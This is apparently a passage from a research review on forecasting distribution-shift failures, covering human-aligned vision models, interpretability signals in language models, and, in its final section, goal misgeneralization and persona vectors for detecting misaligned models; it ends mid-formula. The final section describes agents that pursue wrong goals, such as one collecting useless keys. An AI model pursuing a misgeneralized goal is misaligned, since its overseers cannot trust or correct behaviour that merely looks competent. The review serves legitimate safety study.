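Each audit covers only a few medical models, too few to show whether agreement with people predicts robustness. Everyday photographs allow much larger comparisons because hundreds of trained image networks are available and almost anyone can say what a picture shows or which two of three pictures are most alike.

### The line to beat

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) compared the ID and OOD accuracy of a wide range of models under many distribution shifts. When each model is plotted as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis, the points lie close to a straight line for many of the shifts. This was true for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for satellite images and wildlife photographs from WILDS, and for synthetic images in which models had to work out an object's pose. It also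 held across different network designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

Suppose that for some shift the line is OOD accuracy = 0.9 × ID accuracy − 10, so a model with 80% ID accuracy should have 62% OOD accuracy. A more human-like model with 85% ID accuracy and 66.5% OOD accuracy does 4.5 points better OOD than the first model, but it lies exactly on the line, so the gain is what we would predict from its ID accuracy alone. If it had 80% ID accuracy and 66% OOD accuracy, it would be 4 points above the line, and its resemblance to people might be the reason.

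Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested training methods designed to help models generalize to new settings. They found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as any of these methods across seven image collections. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before that study to inconsistent testing.

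In-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy less reliably for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for the WILDS tumour slides, so another predictor could explain more of the variation there.

### Benchmarks in which shortcuts still work

WILDS tests models on shifts that arise in practice, such as data from a new hospital. BREEDS, a set of four tasks, tests models on subpopulations they didn't see in training. A model might learn the class "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers, then have to recognise poodles and German shepherds as dogs. A shortcut may keep working under either kind of shift. If the photos of poodles also show grass, a model that relies on grass to recognise dogs will still do well.

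Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this problem is widespread. If a benchmark's shift made shortcuts harmful, models that used them to gain ID accuracy should lose OOD accuracy. On many popular benchmarks, ID and OOD accuracy rise together, so they conclude that these benchmarks leave out the harmful shifts they are supposed to test.

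Pooling test images can also hide the harm from relying on a shortcut. Suppose 80 of 100 test images are ordinary and 20 reverse a shortcut. Model A gets 80% of the ordinary images and 60% of the reversed ones right, for an overall accuracy of 76%. Model B, which uses the shortcut more, gets 90% and 30%, for an overall accuracy of 78%. Model B looks more robust, although it is right half as often on the reversed images. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding such groups of images. In widely used benchmarks, the method found groups with related content on which accuracy on the line does not hold.

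Avoiding a shortcut doesn't improve a model's test score if the shortcut still works in the test set. These benchmarks could therefore understate the benefit of human-like concepts, and an improvement on them doesn't necessarily mean that a model has stopped using shortcuts.

### Training on human similarity judgments

The most direct test is to make a model more human-like and see whether it becomes more robust. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, did this with a method called AligNet. They started from 4.7 million answers in which people saw three pictures of objects and picked the odd one out. A network can do the same task by computing the similarity S of each pair. The probability that it treats images i and j as the closest pair, leaving k as the odd one out, is

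exp(S_ij) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)).

If the similarities are 2 for a robin and a sparrow, 1 for the robin and a bus, and 0 for the sparrow and the bus, the network picks the bus with probability 0.67.

The team first adjusted a large network, the teacher, with a linear transformation that brought these probabilities closer to people's answers, including how divided people were. This raised its agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and disagreement among people limits any model to about 66.7%. The team then ran the teacher on ten million sets of three ImageNet pictures and trained other networks, the students, to reproduce its probabilities. A penalty kept each student's weights close to their starting values.

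The table shows what percentage of the time four of the students picked the same odd one out as people. In the middle column, the students learned from the teacher before its adjustment, so their training included no human similarity judgments.

| Student and its original training | Original | Unadjusted teacher | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, labelled images | 34.9 | 47.5 | 60.5 |
| CapPa, captions | 40.6 | 47.0 | 62.1 |
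| DINOv2, images without labels | 51.2 | 49.5 | 62.1 |
| SigLIP, images paired with text | 43.2 | 46.4 | 62.5 |

AligNet improved accuracy on all four BREEDS tasks for every type of model, and the models that started out worst gained most. On several variants of ImageNet, accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 points, though the gains varied with the type of image.

| Test images | Average gain, in points |
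|---|---|
| Original ImageNet test images with corrected labels | 1.5 |
| Blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images | 1.8 |
| Drawings, sculptures and other renditions | 1.4 |
| Natural photographs that tend to fool networks | 5.6 |

The first row is close to a measure of ID accuracy. The gains on corrupted images and renditions are about the same size as the gain in that row, so they could be what the line predicts for slightly better models. The SigLIP models got slightly worse on both. The gain on photographs that fool networks is harder to explain this way, although accuracy on such difficult images may rise quickly as models improve. SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger model, gained little or nothing on the ImageNet variants, and in some cases got worse.

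When models had to learn new classes from one example each, students of the unadjusted teacher did almost as well as AligNet students, so most of the improvement came from copying a strong network. The human judgments added a small but fairly consistent gain, improving results in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset. Muttenthaler and colleagues don't report this comparison for BREEDS.

There is other evidence that the human judgments mattered on BREEDS. The teacher network improved on it after AligNet training, although it had no stronger network to copy, and some students overtook the teacher on one of the four tasks. However, the BREEDS images and the pictures the teacher judged both come from ImageNet, so a student could learn that poodles resemble Dalmatians before the BREEDS test treated poodles as new. Consistent with this, a network with no earlier training that learned only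 from the teacher's judgments matched the other students on two of the BREEDS tasks. It was far behind them at learning ImageNet classes from one example, with about 27% accuracy compared with 56% for SigLIP. The judgments seem to teach the broad categories that BREEDS tests, which is useful but may not help with a new scanner or hospital.

Human similarity judgments also depend on context, so there is no single set of them for a model to match. After seeing a deer, people group a horse-drawn cart with a dog and pick a canoe as the odd one out, whereas a model that ignores the deer groups the cart with the canoe. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) improved the match with people by taking such context into account, even in AligNet models.

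### Training a model where to look

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, tried to make a classifier rely on the object instead of the background. Their method, ALIGN, is unrelated to AligNet. It trains a second network, the masker, to give each pixel a weight between 0 and 1. The masker learns to bring the following difference close to 1:

f_y(x ⊙ M(x)) − f_y(x ⊙ (1 − M(x))),

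where M(x) is the mask for image x, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and f_y is the classifier's probability for the correct label. If the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 from the highlighted part and 0.2 from the rest, the difference is 0.7. Other penalties keep the mask small and smooth. Meanwhile, the classifier learns to make its own saliency map match the mask.

The team tested ALIGN on VLCS, four photograph collections that share five classes. They trained on each collection in turn and tested on the other three, which gives 12 transfers. ALIGN was the most accurate of five methods in eight transfers but did worse than ordinary training in the other four. Its average accuracy was 65.9%, compared with 64.6% for ordinary training. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with OOD accuracy averaged over the three other collections.

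| Training collection | Ordinary ID | ALIGN ID | Ordinary OOD | ALIGN OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 76.9 | 76.8 |
| LabelMe | 80.8 | 80.2 | 71.2 | 77.2 |
| Caltech101 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 44.2 | 46.6 |
| SUN09 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 65.9 | 63.0 |

ID accuracy doesn't explain these changes. With LabelMe, ALIGN's accuracy fell about half a point ID but rose 6 points OOD. With SUN09, it rose almost 2 points ID but fell 3 points OOD. The masks seem to have changed which cues the classifier used, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

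It is less clear that the masks made the classifier more human-like, since no person drew them. Volunteers compared them with outlines from SAM, a general-purpose program for separating the objects in an image, and preferred ALIGN's masks in 149 comparisons and SAM's in 115. In another test, the team trained classifiers to match either SAM's outlines or masks that copied the brightness of each pixel. The brightness masks gave higher ID accuracy than SAM's outlines on all four collections, although people wouldn't use brightness to pick out a dog in a picture.

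### Comparing existing models

The claim that reliance on human-recognizable concepts predicts robust generalization is about existing models, whereas training experiments can show that a change makes a model more robust. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) compared 491 computer vision models.

They found a U-shaped relationship between agreement with people and few-shot learning (learning a new task from a handful of examples). The models that agreed with people most and least both did better than the models in between. A simple correlation could miss this pattern. If three models have agreement scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and accuracies of 70%, 60% and 70%, the correlation is zero.

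Their robustness results were more favourable, as highly aligned models performed better under distribution shifts and on natural images that fool networks. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human alignment is often sufficient for robustness and for learning from limited data, but not necessary. If so, a high alignment score would suggest that a model is robust, but a low score would not reliably identify fragile models, because some robust models also score low. Existing models also differ in size, training data and in-distribution accuracy, any of which might explain why the aligned ones were more robust.

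### Robust models that disagree with people

If models can be robust without resembling people, some robust models should classify images quite differently from the way people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, found many such models. They took four classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples and used an image generator to make pictures that two of the classifiers confidently labeled differently. For instance, one might label a picture a golden retriever and the other a container ship. Ten people chose between the two labels for each of 1,008 such pictures, and 60 people took part in all.

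On pictures designed to make them disagree with another classifier, the four classifiers matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other people who saw the same picture matched an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers did no better than chance even on pictures where all ten people agreed.

The four agreement rates had to average about 50%, because the two classifiers behind each picture gave opposite answers and any human choice matched exactly one of them. One classifier could still have matched people far more often than the others. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier's agreement rate was about 86%, but no classifier stood out in the real data.

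Pictures designed to make other classifiers disagree give a fairer idea of how closely these models resemble people in general. On those pictures, the four models matched people's choices 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Another 17 robust models, which weren't used to make the pictures, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures may still exaggerate this gap, because the team selected them for making models of this kind disagree.

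Among the 17 models, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with ordinary accuracy or with accuracy under attack. But all of them ranked near the top for robustness, and a correlation is harder to detect when models differ so little. The study also measured robustness as resistance to tiny changes in the pixels, not as accuracy on data from a new hospital. It is therefore good evidence that a robust model need not be human-like, but it doesn't test whether a human-like model is likely to be robust.

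### Shape, texture and the training objective

A model can also resemble humans by using the same cues to recognize objects. Researchers test this with pictures that combine, say, the shape of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. A model's shape bias is how often it picks the shape, counting only answers that match the shape or the texture. If it answers "cat" for 60 pictures, "elephant" for 20 and something else for 20, its shape bias is 60/80, or 75%. People's shape bias is about 96%.

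Chang Ortega and colleagues included shape bias among six tests of human likeness. They kept the network design and training data fixed and changed only the balance between two goals in

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x).

The first term on the right rewards a network for choosing the correct label y for an image x, and the second for learning what images generally look like. The team trained 11 versions, ranging from only the first goal to only the second. On all six tests, the most human-like version was between these extremes. This "sweet spot" is a balance between the two training goals, so it doesn't mean that a moderate resemblance to people is best.

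Because the data and design stayed the same, the differences in human likeness must come from the training goal. The mixed versions also did well on distorted images, but changing the goal could have affected human likeness and robustness separately, so the experiment can't show that one led to the other. Chang Ortega and colleagues also cite work in which blurring an ordinary classifier's input reproduced part of the shape-bias advantage that researchers had credited to learning what images look like. So a model can become more shape-biased without learning anything new about objects.

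### Errors under harder shifts

How closely a model resembles people can also depend on how severe the shift is. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, measured severity by how much a distortion reduces people's own accuracy. Their score is

Δ = (l_distorted − l_clear) / s_clear,

where each l is people's average accuracy on a log-odds scale, and s_clear is the standard deviation of those values for clear images. If people are right 95% of the time on clear images and 80% on blurred ones, the log-odds are 2.94 and 1.39. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the score is −3.1.

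Models that learn from both images and text had the most consistently human-like errors under mild and severe distortions. Other rankings changed with severity. According to the paper's abstract, convolutional networks, an older design, were more human-like than vision transformers under mild distortions and less so under severe ones, but according to its introduction, the reverse is true. Either way, scores on mildly blurred pictures may not rank models correctly for heavily blurred ones. No model's errors matched people's as closely as people's errors matched one another's.

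The scale suits distortions that affect both people and models. On this scale, a new metal token in the corner of an X-ray would count as almost no shift, because a radiologist would ignore it, but it could ruin the predictions of a model that relied on the old token.

### Holding accuracy and training data fixed

To test whether resemblance adds anything to ID accuracy as a predictor, researchers could fit

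OOD accuracy = b₀ + b₁ × ID accuracy + b₂ × resemblance

to models with the same training data and check whether b₂ is above zero. With b₂ = 10, for example, two models with equal ID accuracy and resemblance scores of 0.4 and 0.6 would differ by 2 points after the shift.

Training data can make a model both more human-like and more robust. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that networks trained on large, varied collections, or on images with text, tend to agree better with people. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2025) warn that such collections may already contain the kinds of image that a test treats as new. A network trained on thousands of sketches from the web may do well on a test with sketches for that reason alone. Broad coverage also doesn't make shortcuts harmless. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI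 Applications*, Salaudeen criticises the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use.

The AligNet experiments include three vision transformers of different sizes, all trained on the same labelled ImageNet pictures. Before AligNet training, the smallest agreed with people on 39.3% of odd-one-out choices, compared with about 35% for the two larger models, and was the most accurate on all four BREEDS tasks. After AligNet training, the largest agreed with people most, at 60.8% compared with 59.4% for the smallest, and was the most accurate on BREEDS. Both times, the model that most resembled people was also the most robust, but with only three models, size could easily explain both resemblance and robustness.

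Muttenthaler and colleagues already have most of what a better test needs. Students of the adjusted and unadjusted teachers learn from the same images and the same underlying network, and differ mainly in whether human judgments shaped the teacher's answers. Pairing students with the same ID accuracy, one from each teacher, and comparing them on BREEDS and on the photographs that fool networks would show how much the human judgments add to robustness.

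## Which internal signals predict failure on unseen data?

A forecast of failure can use anything measurable inside a model, whether or not a person would recognise it. The easiest signal to measure is the model's confidence, the probability it gives its own answer. Language models produce answers in pieces called tokens, so a common confidence score is the average log-probability of those tokens. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is (ln 0.9 + ln 0.4)/2 = −0.51, equivalent to a geometric mean probability of 0.6 per token. A signal that takes more work to measure should predict failure better than confidence does, or improve the forecast when combined with it.

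### Checking that a known step still happens

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, started from steps that a language model takes when it gets a task right, then checked whether the model still takes them on new inputs. In one task, they asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether an item's price fell within a range, such as whether $7 is between $5 and $10. Earlier research suggested that language models do this by checking whether the price is above the lower bound (P) and whether it is below the upper bound (Q). The answer is yes only if both are true.

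An interchange intervention can show where the model stores Q. Suppose the model correctly says that a $12 item does not cost between $5 and $10, so P is true and Q is false. The researcher copies the part of the activations thought to hold Q from the $7 question into the $12 question and lets the rest of the model run. If that part does hold Q, the answer changes to yes, although the text still says $12. With r for the activations at one layer, the swap is

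r_new = r_base + Π(r_source − r_base),

where Π keeps only the directions thought to hold Q. If r_base is (2, 5), r_source is (4, 1) and only the first number carries Q, r_new is (4, 5). A search procedure adjusts the directions until as many swaps as possible give the answers that the two-check description predicts.

Huang and colleagues use a method they call counterfactual simulation to forecast whether the model is right about a new question, such as one that gives prices in pounds instead of dollars. They copy the model's value of Q from the new question into several familiar questions that the model answers correctly, and count how often the result is the answer the description predicts. If 9 of 10 swaps give the predicted answer, the model probably computed Q properly and its answer to the new question is probably right, but if only 4 do, that answer is suspect. They do the same for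 P.

In the other four tasks, the model had to pick out the name a passage mentions only once, name a city's country, answer multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam collection, and avoid identifying Harry Potter passages when told not to. Each task had two shifts, which changed things like the wording or language but not the correct answer. The model had answered half the questions in each test set correctly, and the AUROC measured how well a signal separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

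The table gives AUROCs for six of the ten shifts. The confidence column shows the best of four versions of the score. The probe predicts correctness from the activations at the last token of the prompt.

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Unrepeated name, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
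| City's country, different language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| City's country, misleading examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten shifts, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. The probe scored 0.955 on ordinary price questions but only 0.627 when the currency changed. It had probably learned a shortcut, relying on a feature that merely correlated with correct answers on familiar prompts.

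Confidence predicted failure inconsistently. A version that scored only the answer reached 0.931 on longer Harry Potter passages but 0.491 on the reworded question, so someone choosing a version in advance could easily have picked a bad one.

In a further test with the city task, the extra work of counterfactual simulation helped only when the shift lowered accuracy substantially. The prompt contained two example cities from one country, followed by a question about a city elsewhere. Examples from Vietnam lowered the model's accuracy only from 90% to 89%, while examples from Suriname lowered it to 72%. Counterfactual simulation scored about 0.93 in both cases, but the best confidence score fell from 0.933 with Vietnam to 0.739 with Suriname.

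On MMLU, counterfactual simulation had no clear advantage over confidence. It scored 0.785 on ordinary questions, compared with 0.810 for confidence, but it scored higher than confidence when Huang and colleagues added a distracting option. They suggest that it had no clear advantage because questions on abstract algebra and international law share little except the multiple-choice format. The only step they could check was how the model selects the position of its answer, which a model can do perfectly even after choosing the wrong option.

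The method therefore depends on someone having worked out the steps of the task. It also needs the new input and several extra runs of the model, so it is more suitable for monitoring a model in use than for approving one beforehand. Even a variable that drives the answer may not predict whether the answer is correct. Some early-layer locations passed the swap test almost perfectly but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes those values easily even when it goes on to make a mistake.

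### Units that nobody has named

A model can also reuse the same internal parts on new inputs without anyone knowing what those parts do. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) examined this reuse in 13 language models. The median model solved 87.4% of sums written in digits, but only 36.4% of the same sums written in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

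The team compared each sum with the same sum with plus and minus swapped, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They estimated how much each unit contributed to the model's preference for one answer over the other, and called the 1% that contributed most the circuit. The method required neither the correct answers nor a description of the steps.

The overlap between two circuits is the number of units in both divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 units each that share 25 have an overlap of 25/175, or 0.14. The average overlap with the digit circuit was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, and accuracy ranked the languages in the same order. Models with more overlap also did better in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58). The correlation for Italian, 0.47, was not statistically significant.

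For individual sums, the signal was better at predicting failure than success. The model almost always got a sum written in words wrong if the sum barely engaged the digit circuit. Strong engagement made a correct answer more likely, but the model still often failed.

In one model, de Varda and colleagues compared this circuit signal with two probes and two measures of confidence. The signal matched or beat both probes. But the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, a simple measure of uncertainty, explained slightly more of the variation in correctness than the signal did in English (11.9% against 11.0%) and much more in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%). The signal still added some information beyond entropy in all three languages.

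### A pattern that predicts a rule without producing it

Both of these methods examine the model while it processes the new input. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried the harder task of predicting how a model would treat new data after examining the model only on familiar data. They trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to label strings of brackets as true or false.

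Two rules fitted every training string. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before its partner opens. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j, a string of length n is nested when

o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j.

The string `())(()` has three brackets of each kind, so it is true under the counting rule. The number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets, o(j) − c(j), runs 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0. It falls below zero at the third bracket, which breaks the nesting rule. The training data contained no strings on which the rules disagreed.

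All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On strings where the rules disagreed, 66 models followed the counting rule every time and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 judged these strings by their first bracket, a rule they did not use on familiar strings, where it would have failed. This is what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification.

To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that determine how much it draws on each position in the input. They flagged a head if its weights separated positions where o(j) < c(j) from the others in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. Among two- and three-layer models with a flagged head, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Models with a flagged head made up 68%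 of all those that mostly followed the rule.

They also trained predictors on some models and tested them on others. The table gives AUROCs for predicting which models would follow the nesting rule. "Attention statistics" are general measures that don't take nesting into account, such as how much attention goes to the last tenth of the string. "Training settings" are the network's depth and width and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

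| Predictor | Test models with familiar settings | Test models with new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The general statistics predicted failure at least as well as the pattern a person would recognise. Training settings did best when other models with the same settings were available for comparison, but were almost useless otherwise.

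Li and colleagues then forced every head to spread its attention evenly, which removes any pattern. If the flagged heads carried out the nesting rule, the models should have followed it less after this change. That happened for models whose heads consistently attended to violations. But models whose heads attended to violations only when the last position was itself a violation followed the rule more, so this second pattern interfered with the rule even though it was correlated with it.

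That result is less of a problem for the forecast than it seems, because the team sorted heads by their behaviour on the new strings, while the forecast uses only familiar ones. On the new strings, a quarter of the second type changed their behaviour and attended to violations. When the team instead sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, removing the attention patterns tended to lower nesting accuracy for both types.

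The intervention's effects on familiar and new strings were also only weakly correlated (0.24). On familiar strings, it lowered accuracy by just 0.6% on average. Finding that a component hardly matters on ordinary data is therefore weak evidence that it won't matter after a shift. Lee and colleagues cite a similar problem, in which a feature linked to refusing requests in chat-formatted text did not carry over to web text.

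A second experiment gives a cleaner example of a predictor that the model does not seem to use. In it, 79 language models turned statements into questions. Given "The cat who can't swim does purr", a model should move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front and produce "Does the cat who can't swim purr?" A model that moves the first auxiliary instead would produce "Can't the cat who swim does purr?" In the training data, the first auxiliary was always the main clause's, so both rules gave the right answer.

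Li and colleagues flagged the 59 models with an early head that attended to the main auxiliary in most familiar sentences. About 76% of them moved the correct verb in new sentences, compared with about 40% of the other 20 models. The AUROC on held-out models was 0.76, compared with 0.72 for general attention statistics. Removing the pattern changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, but the models may have had backup mechanisms, so this doesn't prove that they didn't use the pattern.

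### The shape of a class

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) uses the shape of an image classifier's internal representations, rather than named concepts, to predict how useful the network will be for classes it has never seen. In the layer just before the output, each image is a point in a high-dimensional space, and the images of one class form a cloud. The team measured the shape of these clouds on familiar data.

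The effective dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which a cloud spreads, with more weight on the points that matter most for separating the classes. A simpler measure, the participation ratio, shows the idea. If λᵢ is the variance of the cloud in direction i, the ratio is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

With variances of 4 and 4, this is 64/32 = 2. With variances of 7 and 1, it is 64/50 = 1.28, because nearly all the spread is in one direction.

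Utility runs from 0 to 1. It falls when the network places images of the same class closer together without making the classes much easier to separate, and it approaches 0 if each class collapses to a single point. Low dimension and low utility both suggest that the network has discarded differences that didn't matter for its original classes but that it may need to tell two kinds of aircraft apart. Chou and colleagues connect this loss to shortcut learning, but they did not check which features the networks had kept.

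One study trained many networks on CIFAR-10 with different settings, then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its features to recognise new classes. Networks with higher effective dimension and utility usually did better on the new classes, and these measures predicted performance more consistently than in-distribution accuracy did.

For a more realistic test, they took 20 network designs from the software library PyTorch, each with an older set of trained weights and a newer set that was more accurate on ImageNet. For each design, they predicted that the set with higher effective dimension and utility would transfer better, and made no prediction if the differences were within the margin of error. They then compared the two sets on nine other image datasets, from flowers to skin lesions. In one design, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.1% to 82.7%, but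 effective dimension fell from 10.5 to 8.8 and accuracy at identifying aircraft fell from 41.8% to 28.0%.

The predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). The paper reports that choosing the set with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time, but that figure matches 67 of the 180 comparisons for all 20 designs, not just these 126. A fairer baseline is always choosing the older set, which would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons. The geometric measures favoured the older set for 13 of the 14 designs with a prediction, so the whole gain of seven comparisons came from the remaining design. On the two largest vision transformers, the predictions were right in only 5 of 18 comparisons.

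This is good evidence that ImageNet accuracy can be a poor guide to which weights will transfer best, but much weaker evidence that cloud shape can identify the better set of weights in a given case. Eight of the 14 designs also belong to one family. Other geometric measures, including the participation ratio, did about as well, with 62% to 76% of predictions correct.

The advantage of geometry also depended on the shift. ID accuracy was the best predictor when the classes stayed the same but the images were noisy or blurred, as it is where accuracy on the line holds. Untrained networks also have a high dimension, so a high value is not a good sign in itself. The measure is useful only for comparing trained networks with similar ID accuracy.

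### Recognisable, used, both or neither

| Study | Signal | Would people recognise it? | Does the model use it? | What changes | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A known step in the task | Yes | Yes | Wording, language or format | Whether an answer is right |
| De Varda and colleagues | Units that matter most for sums in digits | No | Yes | Digits become words | Whether an answer is right; which models do better |
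| Li and colleagues | Attention that tracks structure | Yes | Sometimes | Two rules that agreed now disagree | Which rule a model follows |
| Chou and colleagues | Shape of each class's cloud | No | Not tested | New classes | Which weights transfer better |

A useful signal doesn't have to be recognisable to people. The digit circuit and the class clouds have no names, and on the bracket task general attention statistics did as well as heads that tracked nesting. The question-forming models suggest that the model doesn't have to use the signal either. A variable the model does use may still be a poor signal, since some early-layer locations that Huang and colleagues tested drove the answer but predicted correctness poorly.

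Whether the model uses a signal seems to matter most for predicting whether a particular answer is right. A probe can rely on anything that accompanied correct answers on familiar inputs, and a new currency or phrasing can break that link. The link is harder to break when the signal helps cause the answer. For whole models, though, an internal pattern can predict behaviour without causing it, because training may produce both. Li and colleagues note that red hair is associated with sensitivity to some kinds of pain, though it doesn't cause that sensitivity.

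Such correlations may not hold when models are trained differently. On the bracket task, the AUROC for nesting heads fell from 0.85 to 0.73 under new training settings. The geometric measures' failure on the two large vision transformers may be another example, since most of the other designs were of a different type.

Human concepts were most useful for deciding where to look. Huang and colleagues used the two-check description to work out what to find inside the model and what each swap should do. Their method lost its clear advantage on MMLU, where nobody had such a description. In principle, the same approach could help with the pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues studied. If researchers could locate the part that represents cloudy patches in the lung, they could copy its value from a new X-ray into familiar ones. If the network had instead based its answer for the new X-ray on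 a metal token, the swap would often fail to reproduce that answer.

None of the four studies tested a shift like the move to a new hospital where a cue has stopped working. The bracket and question tasks come closest, because two rules fit the training data but gave different answers on the new data. But the researchers knew both rules in advance and could look for signs of the right one. At a new hospital, people may not know what the alternative to the right rule is.

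The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) is an open competition that is now testing internal signals on harder problems. Entrants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem, a language model that solved it and a type of change to the problem. They must predict whether the model will still solve most of the altered versions. The test problems are secret, so entrants must commit to a method before seeing the results. Most audits of medical models did not require this.

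In early trials with one model, a probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures varied widely between parts of the data. Submissions to the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* closed on October 25, 2026, and the challenge page lists a workshop for December 11.

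## Can internal concepts forecast misaligned behaviour in language models?

Some of the small networks trained on bracket strings learned to count brackets and others learned to check nesting, because both rules fitted the training data. Developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale. A model trained to be honest and helpful on familiar requests may learn some other rule that gives the same answers to those requests.

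### Pursuing the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the version of this problem that most worries alignment researchers, in which an agent trained by trial and reward keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In the paper's example, an agent learns a video game in which a coin always lies at the end of the level. When researchers move the coin, the agent still avoids obstacles and runs to the end, often without collecting the coin. The paper compares this to classifiers that use unreliable features, such as the metal token in Zech and colleagues' X-rays.

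A better concept detector makes an image classifier more accurate before and after a distribution shift, even if the classifier sometimes follows a shortcut. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that an agent with the wrong goal may do more harm if it becomes better at planning. The paper cites an agent that needed keys to open boxes and learned to collect as many keys as it could. When keys became plentiful, it kept collecting them even though most were useless.

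Such cases are hard to identify in practice. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) counts a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting and its behaviour fits some other goal. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that a system with a wrong goal often looks merely incompetent, and that nobody could yet prove that a system had learned a particular wrong goal. More training data may not rule the problem out. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use their trade-off between loss and complexity to argue that training could favour a simple misaligned solution over a complex aligned one, even when the data specify the right behaviour perfectly.

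If developers could tell from a language model's internals which rule it had learned, they could act before it misbehaved. Researchers have the same hope for models that grade arthritis from X-rays using concepts such as bone spurs, but language models have no equivalent of the radiologist's checklist. Radiologists can point to a bone spur and define the arthritis grade partly by it. People disagree about whether a tactful omission is dishonest, and no profession has agreed on which properties make a model safe.

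A concept label such as "evil" can cover several different motives. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) divides evil into four kinds: harm as a means to an end, harm in response to a challenge, harm justified by ideals, and harm for pleasure (sadism). In the text it analysed, harm in response to a challenge and harm justified by ideals were rare, and sadism became more common early in the development of the "evil" persona. A measure labelled "evil" could therefore mostly track sadism and miss a model that does harm for the sake of an ideal.

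### Directions, features and neurons

Researchers usually look for such concepts as directions in a model's activations. To find a persona vector, a direction for a character trait, they prompt the model to show the trait and then to show its opposite, and subtract the average activations:

v = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations with its opposite).

Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes, which researchers call steering, should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken the trait.

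This method requires someone to name the trait first. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without being given any names. It learns a long list of directions dᵢ and tries to rebuild each set of activations a from only a few of them. A common version minimises

‖a − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|,

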